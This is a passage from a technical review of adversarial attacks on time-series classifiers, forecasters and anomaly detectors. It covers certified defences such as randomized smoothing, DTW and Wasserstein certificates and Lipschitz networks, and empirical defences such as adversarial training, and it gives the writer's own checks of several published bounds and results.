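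The printed bound also seems to depend on the noise covariance the wrong way round. It shrinks as the covariance grows, but wider noise distributions overlap more, so the permitted shift should grow. For example, recording acceleration in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the readings by 100 and the covariance by 10,000. The permitted shift should also become 100 times larger, but the formula makes it 100 times smaller. Using the inverse of the covariance, as the standard formula for the divergence does, would remove the inconsistency. Belkhouja and Doppa print the same bound in a 2023 summary of their work.

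On WISDM, an activity-recognition dataset, Belkhouja and Doppa report a bound of 1 or more for about 28% of the test series, with noise whose covariance matrix has 0.1 on the diagonal. For a single channel with a variance of 0.1, using the inverse would reduce a bound of 1 to 0.1. Their algorithm also puts the observed vote shares directly into the formula, without the confidence bounds that a smoothing certificate needs.

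A further lemma extends the bound from the mean to other statistics. Its proof fails for kurtosis because it assumes that the average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ always rises or always falls as μ increases, when the average falls to a minimum and then rises. Once the covariance is corrected, the TSA-STAT certificate guarantees robustness only against constant offsets, which an L2 certificate already covers up to a certain size.

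### Moving part of the signal in time

The Wasserstein distance treats a series as a pile of material spread over time, and measures the work needed to rearrange one pile into another. For two series u and v of length n with non-negative values that sum to 1, it is

d(u, v) = Σᵢ |(u₁ + … + uᵢ) − (v₁ + … + vᵢ)|

The distance grows with how far the material moves, which is why the table gives values of 1 and 50. It is undefined when every reading is raised, because that changes the total and rearranging material cannot. L2 distance is the same for the two moves in the table, and DTW with unlimited stretching gives both a distance of zero.

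Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, used this distance to attack classifiers of electrocardiograms. Their attack changed the label of up to 100% of the series in one dataset, 62% in another and 74% in a third. They then tested Wasserstein smoothing, a certified defence that Levine and Feizi developed for images. It adds Laplace noise to the plan for moving material between time steps, instead of adding Gaussian noise to the readings.

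Write q for the average score that the classifier gives to the correct class under this noise, σ for the noise parameter and ζ for the radius. The class is guaranteed to stay on top for every series within Wasserstein distance ζ if

q ≥ e^(2√2·ζ/σ) · (1 − q)

Solving for the radius gives ζ = (σ/(2√2)) · ln(q/(1 − q)). With σ = 0.01 and q = 0.99, the radius is about 0.016. The guarantee then covers an attacker who moves 1.6% of the signal by one time step, or 0.16% by ten.

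With σ = 0.01, Wang and colleagues could certify every test series at radii below 0.01, but certified accuracy then fell as the radius grew. They averaged over only 100 noisy copies. Even if all 100 agreed, a confidence bound with a failure probability of 0.001 would put q at 0.933, which gives a certified radius of only about 0.009. Larger radii would need more copies or more noise.

They also ran the defence, with σ = 0.1, on adversarial examples that had already fooled the undefended classifiers. It recovered some correct labels when the alterations were small, but few once the Wasserstein distance exceeded about 0.06. They judged the altered electrocardiograms fairly indistinguishable from the originals at that distance.

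The theorem assumes that the input is a probability distribution. An ordinary electrocardiogram has negative values, so an engineer must first convert it, and the certificate then applies to the converted series. Wasserstein distance alone also does not fully predict how noticeable an alteration is. Wang and colleagues show two adversarial examples, both at a Wasserstein distance of 0.99, and the alteration was much harder to see in the one they had also clipped to a small L-infinity distance.

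### How an L2 radius becomes a DTW radius

At NeurIPS 2025, Liu and colleagues presented what they describe as the first DTW certificate for anomaly detectors. They start with an ordinary smoothing guarantee in L2 distance, then calculate a DTW radius small enough that the guarantee covers every series within it.

**Percentile smoothing.** An anomaly detector's scores may have no upper limit, so a few extreme values can distort their average. Liu and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the window many times and use a percentile of the resulting scores, by default the median. The theorem about noisy forecasts applies here too: an alteration of L2 size r can raise the median no higher than the original percentile

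p̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) + r/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and r = 1, this is the 97.7th percentile. If that percentile lies below the alarm threshold, no alteration of L2 size up to 1 can set off a false alarm. When the percentile is estimated from 1,000 noisy copies, it is enough for the 991st smallest score to lie below the threshold, allowing a 0.001 probability that the guarantee fails through sampling error. By the same argument, if a window already triggers an alarm and the corresponding low percentile lies above the threshold, no alteration of that size can suppress the alarm.

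DTW usually matches only readings that are at most w steps apart. At each step i, let Uᵢ and Lᵢ be the highest and lowest values of x within w steps. These values form an envelope around x. DTW must match the altered reading x′ᵢ with a reading of x between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, so if x′ᵢ lies outside the envelope, the two readings differ by at least the gap between x′ᵢ and the nearer bound. The DTW distance is never smaller than the square root of the sum of these squared gaps, which is called the Keogh lower bound.

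The smoothing guarantee covers every series inside an L2 ball of radius r. It can be converted into a DTW guarantee by finding the largest e such that every series outside the ball has a Keogh bound of at least e. Because the Keogh bound never exceeds the DTW distance, any series with a DTW distance below e must lie inside the ball, where the smoothing guarantee applies.

An altered series can move away from x without leaving the envelope. At step i it can move by up to Δᵢ, the larger of Uᵢ − xᵢ and xᵢ − Lᵢ. The total L2 movement available inside the envelope is R = √(Σ Δᵢ²). If r is no larger than R, a series can reach the edge of the L2 ball with a Keogh bound of zero, so the method gives no positive DTW radius. If r exceeds R, Liu and colleagues give the radius as

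e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

where M is the largest Δᵢ.

A DTW radius of zero should be read as no certificate, because stretched copies of the original series are also at DTW distance zero, and some may lie outside the L2 ball. Liu and colleagues therefore count a window as certified only if its radius is above zero.

The DTW certificate covers only alterations that the L2 certificate already covers, because the whole DTW set has to fit inside the L2 ball. But it shows directly how much stretching is safe, which an L2 radius doesn't. Covering DTW alterations outside the L2 ball would require a different proof.

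The envelope also makes it harder to certify signals that change quickly. With w = 4, wearable readings up to 0.08 seconds apart can match. The L2 radius is at most 1.23 with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, so R must be below 1.23. Over 128 readings, this limit allows an average movement of less than about 0.11 per reading. An acceleration signal that oscillates twice a second with a standard deviation of 1 can change by up to 1.36 in 0.08 seconds. The method could certify a window recorded while the wearer stood still, but probably not one recorded while they walked.

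### A check of the conversion formula

The formula for e appears to be wrong. The following check is this reference's own calculation, and Liu and colleagues have not confirmed it.

The paper's appendix describes a search for the series on the edge of the L2 ball with the smallest Keogh bound. The search uses the full movement Δᵢ at every step and puts all the excess on the single step where Δᵢ is largest. Spreading the excess over all the steps in proportion to Δᵢ gives a smaller bound of exactly r − R. No series outside the ball has a smaller bound than this, because its nearest point within the envelope is at most R from x, so by the triangle inequality the series is more than r − R from the envelope.

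A numerical example shows the difference. Let x alternate between 0 and 1 for 100 steps, and let x′ alternate between 1.2 and −0.2. With w = 1, the envelope runs from 0 to 1 at every step, so each Δᵢ is 1, R is 10 and M is 1. If r = 11.9, the formula gives

e = √(1 + 141.61 − 100) − 1 ≈ 5.5

The two series differ by 1.2 at each step, so their L2 distance is 12. DTW can match each reading of x′ with the next reading of x. The values then differ by 0.2 in 99 pairs and by 1.2 in the two end pairs. The squared differences add up to 99 × 0.04 + 2 × 1.44 = 6.84, so the DTW distance is at most √6.84, or about 2.6. The series x′ is therefore well within the supposed DTW radius but outside the L2 ball that is meant to contain it.

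This produces a false certificate for a simple detector. Suppose its score is the distance that a series has moved from x in the direction of x′, and its alarm threshold is 11.9. The median noisy score is 0 at x and 12 at x′, so the smoothed detector raises an alarm only for x′. The detector's L2 radius at x is correctly given as exactly 11.9, but the formula certifies that x′ gets the same answer as x. Dividing all the values in the series by ten reduces the L2 radius to 1.19, which is achievable with the noise and sample size in the published experiments.

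The check uses the usual definition of DTW. The definition printed in the paper limits every path to T pairs for a window of T steps, which would rule out stretching and make DTW equal to L2 distance. This looks like a mistake, since the rest of the paper depends on stretching.

The correct radius from this method would be r − R. The printed formula gives a radius at least this large, and up to R/M times as large. For windows of 50 steps, R/M is at most √50, or about 7.1. The error affects the reported radii and any certified accuracy or F1-score at a chosen DTW radius. It does not affect the reported share of windows with a certificate, because both formulas give a positive radius exactly when r exceeds R.

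### What the DTW experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested three existing anomaly detectors, COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS, on eight datasets. They used windows of 50 time steps, allowed stretching of up to four steps, and made 1,000 noisy copies of each window, with noise of σ = 0.5. The table shows some of the results, with the radii as published. The F1-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies that the detector finds, and its maximum is 1.

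| Dataset | Detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Mean DTW radius | Windows certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS-TS-WATER | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.189 | 99.46% |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN | DeepSVDDTS | 0.740 | 0.744 | 0.227 | 71.05% |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.013 | 10.56% |
| UCR-1 | DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 0.351 | 74.89% |
| MSL | COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 55.92% |
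| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.86% |

The last row has the highest share of certified windows in the experiment, but its detector is useless. Its F1-score is 0.003, and its ROC AUC is 0.300, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results on SWAN and SMAP, a spacecraft dataset, to the datasets' many channels and high variance, which loosen the Keogh bound. That can't explain the difference between the two SWAN rows. The envelope depends only on the data, so R is the same for both detectors, and the difference must come from how stable their scores are under noise.

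Allowing more stretching lowers the share of certified windows. With COUTA on a dataset of server measurements, the share fell from 82.75% at a limit of two steps to 71.05% at a limit of ten. The mean radius also fell, from 0.090 to 0.074, but the radius at ten steps covers more kinds of alteration. A DTW radius should therefore be reported with its stretching limit.

Three of the largest published radii are hard to reconcile with the stated settings. DeepSVDDTS reached maxima of 2.318, 2.347 and 2.242 on different datasets, but the L2 radius cannot exceed 1.23 with these settings, and even the printed formula can't give a DTW radius larger than the L2 radius it starts from. Either some settings differed from those stated or the code contains another error.

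Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with a DTW-based attack on four datasets. These are the F1-scores:

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, L2-certified defence | Attack, DTW-certified defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Server measurements | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

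The attacker could alter each window by a DTW distance of up to 1.0. COUTA's largest certified radius on any of these datasets was 0.534, even by the printed formula, so none of its certificates covers the full attack. The scores are therefore empirical evidence.

The advantage over the L2-certified defence is also hard to credit to the DTW certificate, because calculating a certificate doesn't change the detector's decisions. By default, the smoothed detector raises an alarm when the median score of the noisy copies exceeds the threshold, which amounts to a majority vote among the copies. The L2-certified method of Cohen and colleagues uses the same vote. If both methods used the same detector and noise, some other difference must explain the gap, perhaps the denoising step that Liu and colleagues add between the noise and the detector.

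### From normalized values to sensor units

Most time-series models receive normalized data, so a certified radius usually applies to the values after preprocessing. An attacker with access to a wearable device, however, changes the readings before preprocessing. Whether a certificate covers an attack therefore depends on how preprocessing changes the distance between the original and altered readings.

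The simplest case is a fixed scale. If the engineer subtracts the training mean from every reading and divides by the training standard deviation s, a radius of r in normalized data corresponds to r·s in sensor units. With s = 3 m/s², an L2 radius of 1.23 becomes 3.69 m/s². If the attacker spreads the change evenly over 128 readings, each reading can change by about 0.33 m/s².

When channels have different scales, the same radius on normalized data allows different changes in each. A radius of 1.23 might let an attacker change a single acceleration reading by 3.69 m/s² if that channel has a standard deviation of 3 m/s², but a single rotation reading by only about 0.6 radians per second if that channel has a standard deviation of 0.5 radians per second. Two engineers who normalize the same data differently can therefore publish the same radius for different sets of allowed changes.

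Many pipelines instead normalize each window by its own mean and standard deviation. An attacker who changes one reading then alters the mean and standard deviation, and so every normalized value. The certificate can still be expressed in terms of correlation. Two normalized windows of 128 readings with correlation ρ are an L2 distance of √(256·(1 − ρ)) apart, so a radius of 1.23 covers every altered window whose correlation with the original is above about 0.994.

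The attacker can add any constant to the readings, or multiply them by any positive number, without changing the correlation. Such a certificate therefore covers a calibration error of any size, as long as the sensor doesn't reach the limit of its range. But it offers very little protection to windows with little movement. If the wearer stands still and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², noise of similar size can change the correlation completely. A radius that allows a change of several m/s² during a run may allow only a few hundredths of 1 m/s² during rest.

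If another kind of preprocessing step never increases the L2 distance between two inputs by more than a factor K, a guaranteed radius of r after the step implies a guaranteed radius of at least r/K before it. A smoothing filter that amplifies no frequency has K = 1. Normalizing each window separately has no finite K that holds for all windows, because it can magnify a nearly flat window without limit.

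### Guarantees for a whole stream

A window certificate covers a single label, but the user of a wearable often cares about a daily total, such as time spent walking. If every window has a certified radius of at least r and the attacker never alters any of them by more than r, none of the labels change. If 5% of the day's 67,500 windows lack a certificate, the attacker might change the labels of all 3,375 of them. Each window accounts for 1.28 seconds of the day, so the total walking time could be wrong by up to 72 minutes.

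The result changes again if the attacker has one L2 limit, B, for the whole day, because they can concentrate their alterations in a few windows and exceed the certified radius there. Changing the label of a window with radius r uses at least r² of the squared limit, B². Each reading belongs to two windows, so one alteration can count towards both, and the attacker can change at most 2(B/r)² labels. With a daily limit ten times the certified radius, that is at most 200 windows, or a little over four minutes of activity. The bound requires every window to have a radius of at least r, and it ignores the small chance that a sampled certificate is wrong.

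The device also has to calculate certificates from the readings it receives, which the attacker may already have altered. A certificate still covers the original window if the alteration is smaller than the radius. For example, if a received window has a radius of 1.23 and the attacker moved it by 0.5, the original lies within that radius and would have had the same label. But the attacker can lower the radius of a received window by as much as they move it, so the share of windows certified on clean test data may overstate the share certified during an attack.

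These calculations treat each window separately. A guarantee is harder to prove when it covers the combined outcome of many noisy decisions and the attacker can react to those decisions. The usual smoothing proof compares a Gaussian noise distribution with a copy shifted by a fixed amount, so it assumes that the alteration does not depend on the noise.

Suppose the wearable saves computation by adding noise to each reading once and reusing the noisy reading in both windows that contain it. The first window's label then reveals something about the noise in the second. An attacker can raise the next readings after seeing "walking" and lower them otherwise. The shift now depends on the noise, so the proof for a single fixed shift no longer applies. Drawing fresh noise for each window restores the guarantee for individual labels. It does not by itself give a smoothing proof about the day's total,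 because the attacker can still choose each alteration after seeing the earlier labels.

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kumar, Levine and Feizi addressed this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards. Their guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the agent's total reward reaches a chosen level. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, since some fixed choice of the attacker's random numbers does at least as much damage. They then extend the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the statistical result behind the ordinary smoothing proof, to attackers that do not use randomness but can still react to what has happened so far, and show that none can push the probability below a limit set by a simpler attack.

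A day of activity recognition appears to fit this framework if each correctly labelled window counts as a reward. The guarantee would then be that, with a certain probability, the device labels at least a certain number of windows correctly. It would not identify which windows, so a fall detector would still need certificates for individual windows, because a single missed window could matter.

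## Empirical robustness and what failed attacks can show

The evidence for an empirical defence is that attacks against it have failed. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, notes that defences for time-series classifiers have relied mainly on adversarial training, which provides no certificate of robustness.

### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

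A successful attack shows that a classifier is not robust at an input, but a failed attack shows only that a particular search found nothing. Suppose that one in every ten billion permitted alterations changes the activity classifier's answer. A million random tries would have a 99.99% chance of missing all of them, while an attack that follows the gradient might find one within a few steps.

*Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) explains that, for a single input, an attack gives an upper bound on the robustness radius and a certificate gives a lower bound. If a smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 1.23 at some window and an attack changes its answer with a perturbation of size 2.0, the largest safe radius lies between 1.23 and 2.0.

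Accuracy under attack on a test set is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, provided that every altered series counted as a successful attack lies in the perturbation set. For a forecaster, the error under attack is a lower bound on the worst possible error.

Running a stronger attack, or several different ones, can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. If one attack leaves 560 of 1,000 windows correctly classified and another leaves 540, true robust accuracy is at most 54%. But the attacks may succeed on different windows, so as few as 100 might survive both. The tightest bound is the share of inputs that survive every attack, which can't be worked out from a table that gives only one accuracy per attack.

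Adaptive attacks matter because a defence can make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. For example, if the wearable rounds its readings before classifying them, the gradient with respect to the raw readings is zero almost everywhere. FGSM then has no direction to follow, but many of the series that fooled the network before may still fool it.

### Re-tests of published image defences

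In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine image defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on disrupted gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training.

Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but defences were still broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all, even though the designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. Neither study drew a random sample, so the counts aren't failure rates for defences in general, but they do show that designers often miss the attack that breaks their own defence.

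In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern among input transformations, denoisers and detectors, which work against known attacks until someone runs a stronger or better-tuned one.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average, over training examples, of

max over δ in S of J(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where S is the set of permitted changes, J is the loss and y is the correct label. At each training step, an attack such as PGD searches for the change that makes the loss largest, and the optimiser then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered series.

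The PGD search usually finds a harmful change, but perhaps not the worst one. As Brau and colleagues point out, adversarial training with PGD therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The trained network can have low loss on the changes PGD found and high loss on others, so it has no guarantee of robustness.

The repeated attacks also slow training. Han used 40 PGD iterations to generate the training examples, and training the InceptionTime network this way took 22 times as long as ordinary training.

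### A classifier at the Large Hadron Collider

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested a network that helps operators at CERN align bent crystals in the Large Hadron Collider. The crystals steer stray particles into an absorber, but only within a narrow range of angles. To find the right angle, operators use a motor to rotate the crystal while monitors record particle losses near the crystal and at the absorber. When the crystal steers particles correctly, which physicists call channelling, losses usually fall at the crystal and peak at the absorber.

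The network labels each window of the two signals as "no channelling", "partial well" (a shallower, unwanted effect) or "channelling". A false "channelling" label can end the scan at a poor angle, while missing real channelling leads to an unnecessary repeat. The study is about noise, and the attack represents the worst noise that could plausibly occur.

**The perturbation set.** Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each separately. Fink and colleagues therefore write the change to channel c at time t as

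δ(t,c) = ε_com(c) · u(t) + ε_ind(c) · v(t,c), with every u and v between −1 and 1

In the main experiment, ε_com was 0.10 and ε_ind was 0.02, measured in standard deviations of the channel within that window. Any reading can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the changes to the two channels at any moment can differ by at most 0.04. A plain L-infinity limit of 0.12 would let them differ by up to 0.24, allowing much larger opposite movements in the two signals, which is how channelling itself appears.

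Before classification, the software subtracts each window's mean, divides by its standard deviation and adds zeros on the left until the window has 630 time steps. Standard attack tools alter the preprocessed window, and Fink and colleagues prove that these tools can produce inputs that no recording could yield.

An attack that alters a normalized window may no longer fool the network once the window is normalized again. For example, the window (−1, 1, −1, 1) has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, like every normalized window. If an attack raises the first value to −0.9, the mean becomes 0.025, so no raw window could have produced the result. Normalizing again gives about (−0.95, 1.00, −1.05, 1.00), which halves the intended change and moves the third value, which the attack had not changed.

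An impossible input refutes nothing, so counting it as a successful attack can push accuracy under attack below true robust accuracy.

Fink and colleagues put the noise model, normalization and padding into an extra layer in front of the network. The attack then searches over u and v, and the gradients pass through the same preprocessing the deployed system uses.

One study ran PGD on 296 test windows with two software packages, Foolbox and ART. For each attack, it reports the share of windows that kept their label according to the package, and the share that kept it after the researchers checked every reported success in the deployed pipeline. The study calls both figures robust accuracy, but they count a window as robust even if its unchanged label is wrong. The network misclassified 6.1% of the unaltered windows, so accuracy under attack in the usual sense, which counts only correct labels,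 could be up to 6.1 percentage points lower.

| Attack setup | Software | Tool-reported | Pipeline-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full noise model and preprocessing | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Full noise model and preprocessing | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their original values | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Changes allowed in the padding | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| One limit for all readings, preprocessing included | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
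| One limit for all readings, preprocessing ignored | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

In the last row, the tool reported changing the labels of 268 windows, but only 69 of these passed the check. When the attack could alter the padding, the tool's robustness figure was too low and the checked figure was too high, because the search had focused on impossible changes and missed possible ones that the full setup found.

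The first two rows differ only in the software used to run PGD. Foolbox changed the labels of 13 more windows than ART, so its figure is the tighter bound.

The fifth row is harder to interpret. If the check enforced the whole noise model, 66.9% would be a tighter bound than 79.4% for the same perturbation set, because a valid counterexample counts no matter which search finds it. More likely, the check is looser than the noise model. Fink and colleagues say it tests the padding and the limit for each channel, and an alteration can pass both tests without the required link between the channels.

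**Fine-tuning.** They then continued training the network on PGD examples and repeated the test at three noise levels:

| Shared and separate noise limits | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean accuracy) | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The largest gain is 18.6 percentage points, or 55 more windows. Clean accuracy improved by only one window, which is too little to support Fink and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning also helps on unaltered data. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, so a different attack might cause more failures. Even this attack changed 42% of the labels at the highest noise level, and Fink and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous alignment remains challenging.

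Operators look at trends across many windows, so an isolated error may do little harm. Fink and colleagues therefore define an adversarial sequence as a run of misclassified windows in which overlapping windows share the same altered readings. Each window adds one new reading to the previous one, so once the attacker has altered a window, they can choose only how to change the newest reading in the next.

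One test used a single recorded scan to look for one alteration that would affect windows 190 to 205 together. The resulting alteration lowered the network's confidence in "channelling" throughout the region and changed the labels to "partial well". The probabilities moved smoothly, with no sudden jump to alert an operator. This shows that lasting errors are possible, but not how common they are, because the test covered only one scan.

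Fink and colleagues didn't attempt formal verification because of the normalization step. This step involves a variance, a square root and a division, all computed from the input itself. A verifier needs a sound approximation of each operation to propagate a whole set of inputs through the step, and Fink and colleagues leave designing these approximations to future work.

Randomized smoothing could treat the whole pipeline as a black box, but it would need to certify a very large radius. In the longest windows, changing all 1,260 readings by 0.12 standard deviations gives an L2 perturbation of about 4.3 standard deviations. Certifying that radius would require noise about 1.1 times as large as the signal's variation, even if 100,000 noisy copies all agreed.

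### Random augmentation and moving targets

Han tried to match adversarial training with less computation, using two defences based on five random changes to the input: adding uniform noise to random readings, setting scattered readings to zero, setting whole segments to zero, adding Gaussian noise, and smoothing. One defence picks one of these changes, or none, at random each time. The other trains six networks, one for each option, and averages their outputs.

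Training the ensemble took 29.37% as long as adversarial training on InceptionTime, and about 16% as long on a ResNet. It still took more than six times as long as training one undefended network, because it requires training six networks separately.

Han tested the defences on the UCR archive against six white-box attacks, each limited to changes of 0.1 per reading. Besides FGSM, BIM and PGD, these were GM, which produces smooth perturbations, SWAP, which exploits the second-ranked class, and C&W, which looks for a small change that causes an error. These are the accuracies for InceptionTime:

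| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Random choice of change | Six-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 80.7% | 62.1% | 83.9% |
| FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 53.9% | 54.3% |
| GM | 47.8% | 55.6% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| SWAP | 46.3% | 50.9% | 57.3% | 58.1% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 54.3% | 55.9% |
| C&W | 44.6% | 52.0% | 53.2% | 57.2% |

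The ensemble did better than adversarial training against every attack except BIM. Under the most damaging attack on each defence, the ensemble's accuracy was 54.3% and adversarial training's was 50.9%. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the true values could be in the opposite order.

Han doesn't report an attack adapted to the random changes. His theoretical argument for the defence assumes that the attacker computes the gradient for one random change while the model applies another. The attacker's gradient is then poorly aligned with the model's, which weakens the attack. The argument doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who would take the randomness into account. Han also doesn't compare his method with an ensemble of six ordinary networks, so it's unclear how much the augmentation contributes beyond the averaging.

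A moving-target defence keeps a pool of models and changes which ones it uses, so the attacker has no fixed target. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) apply this to forecasting. They train one network, make copies with random noise added to the weights of a single component, such as the attention layers, and train the copies on adversarial examples. Each forecast is the average of several randomly chosen copies. For comparison, they build another pool by adding noise to all the weights.

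The table gives some of their forecast errors under attack (root mean squared error, so lower is better). The data are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the limit is the largest permitted change to any reading.

| Dataset, attack and limit | No defence | Noise in all weights | MorphStrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household appliances, BIM, 0.1 | 0.306 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Household appliances, BIM, 0.5 | 3.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
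| Jena weather, FGSM, 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.108 |
| Jena weather, FGSM, 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 |
| Jena weather, BIM, 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Jena weather, BIM, 0.5 | 0.434 | 0.143 | 0.141 |

The main result is the 97.97% reduction in the second row. The simpler pool achieves almost the same reduction, so adding noise to a single component can't explain it. The comparison with no defence is also uneven, because the copies had adversarial training and the original network didn't. Each pool was trained on the same type of attack later used to test it. Since the data run from 0 to 1, clipping the undefended network's forecasts to that range would have kept its error to about 1 at most.

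The nearly constant errors under BIM are suspicious. With a limit of 0.5, the attacker can set every reading to 0.5 and erase all the information in the input. A forecaster that uses its input should then do noticeably worse than under a limit of 0.1. Either BIM failed to find strong attacks or the defended models had learned to mostly ignore the input. The error on unaltered data would help distinguish these explanations, but the results tables don't include it.

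The FGSM results mostly measure tolerance of random noise, because this version of the attack first adds random noise up to the full limit and then takes a gradient step of only 0.02. On the Jena weather data, MorphStrata did worse under this attack than the undefended network.

Bhardwaj and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knows the pool could look for one alteration that worsens the average forecast. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, warn that models in an ensemble often share the same vulnerabilities, in which case switching between them offers little protection. The pools also took between 6 and 91 times as long to train as the original network.

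Some time-series work does test attackers who know about the defence. In *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification*, Abdu-Aguye (2025) evaluated FeMPure, which repairs distorted features inside the network, against attackers with and without that knowledge. He reports that it outperformed adversarial training. Such tests are better evidence than attacks designed for an undefended model, but given the history of the image defences, an independent re-test would still be valuable.

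### When a Lipschitz network is provable

"Implicit robustness", the 2026 survey's term for robustness without a certificate, describes how a model comes to resist attacks, through its training or design. The term is a poor guide to the evidence for that robustness, because the same design, such as a Lipschitz-constrained network, can be a provable or an empirical defence.

Let F(x) be the list of scores, or logits, that a network gives to the classes. The network has Lipschitz constant L in L2 distance if, for every x and δ,

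‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

The margin m is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. To close it, an attacker must lower one score by some amount a and raise another by b, with a + b at least m. The scores then move by an L2 distance of at least √(a² + b²), which is never less than (a + b)/√2. An alteration δ can therefore reduce the margin by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, and the answer can't change within the radius

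R = m / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 1.4 and L = 10, the certified radius is about 0.099. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, with no sampling and no failure probability α. A large margin does not show robustness unless L is also known, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the margin by ten without making the network more robust.

As *LiST* (2026) explains, computing the exact constant L is NP-hard, so designers usually multiply the layers' constants to get an upper bound. The resulting certificate is valid, but its radius is often tiny. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which reduces the radius in the example to about 0.001.

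It is better to build the limit into the network from the start. Brau and colleagues describe layers whose construction keeps the constant at 1 or below, and optimisers that keep it there after every update. Other methods only penalise the network for exceeding the limit, which brings the weights close to meeting it but does not guarantee that they do. A network trained with such a penalty is only an empirical defence until someone computes a valid bound for its final weights.

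The network also needs large margins. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) introduced a way to encourage them by adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class during training. This trains the network to score the correct class far enough above the others to certify a radius of c.

Sampling can't certify a radius because the steepest change found in a sample is only a lower bound on L. A steeper change may exist elsewhere, just as a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example. If the sampled estimate of L is 10 but the true value is 13, the claimed radius of 0.099 is larger than the 0.076 that the theorem supports. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) found that random sampling consistently underestimated the constant. Its certified upper bounds were within 1% of the empirical lower bounds for short sequences and within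 about 30% for long ones.

Provable designs exist for time series. In *EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks*, Neacșu, Pesquet and Burileanu classify hand gestures from muscle signals using networks with non-negative weights, which lets them derive accurate bounds on the Lipschitz constant L.

### CASLCNet, a partly constrained network

CASLCNet, a network for electrocardiograms introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (2024), is a harder case to classify. Its final layers consist of units that compute

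u(x) = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

where x is the list of features entering the unit, w is a stored pattern and b is a constant. If no feature changes by more than ε, the output can't change by more than ε either. These layers therefore have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in L-infinity distance.

But the attacker alters the electrocardiogram, which first passes through residual layers with no limit on how much they can amplify a change. If those layers could amplify a change by at most K, the certified L-infinity radius would be the margin divided by 2K. The paper doesn't give a value for K.

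CASLCNet may have no finite Lipschitz constant K. One part of the network makes a preliminary prediction and rescales the features using the weights for the predicted class. These weights generally jump when the preliminary prediction changes from one class to another, so an arbitrarily small change in the input can cause a sizeable change in the features. A function with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. CASLCNet is an empirical defence because there is no certificate for the complete network.

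The attack results also show that accuracy under one attack can be far above true robust accuracy. On 450 test recordings from the CPSC2018 dataset, accuracy was 84.89% both without an attack and under PGD with a limit of 0.01. MI-FGSM, a version of BIM with momentum, reduced it to 61.33% under the same limit. PGD with a limit ten times larger reduced it only to 74.67%, although true robust accuracy at that limit can't exceed 61.33%, since the larger limit also allows the MI-FGSM perturbations. The network had trained on PGD examples, which may be why PGD had so little effect.

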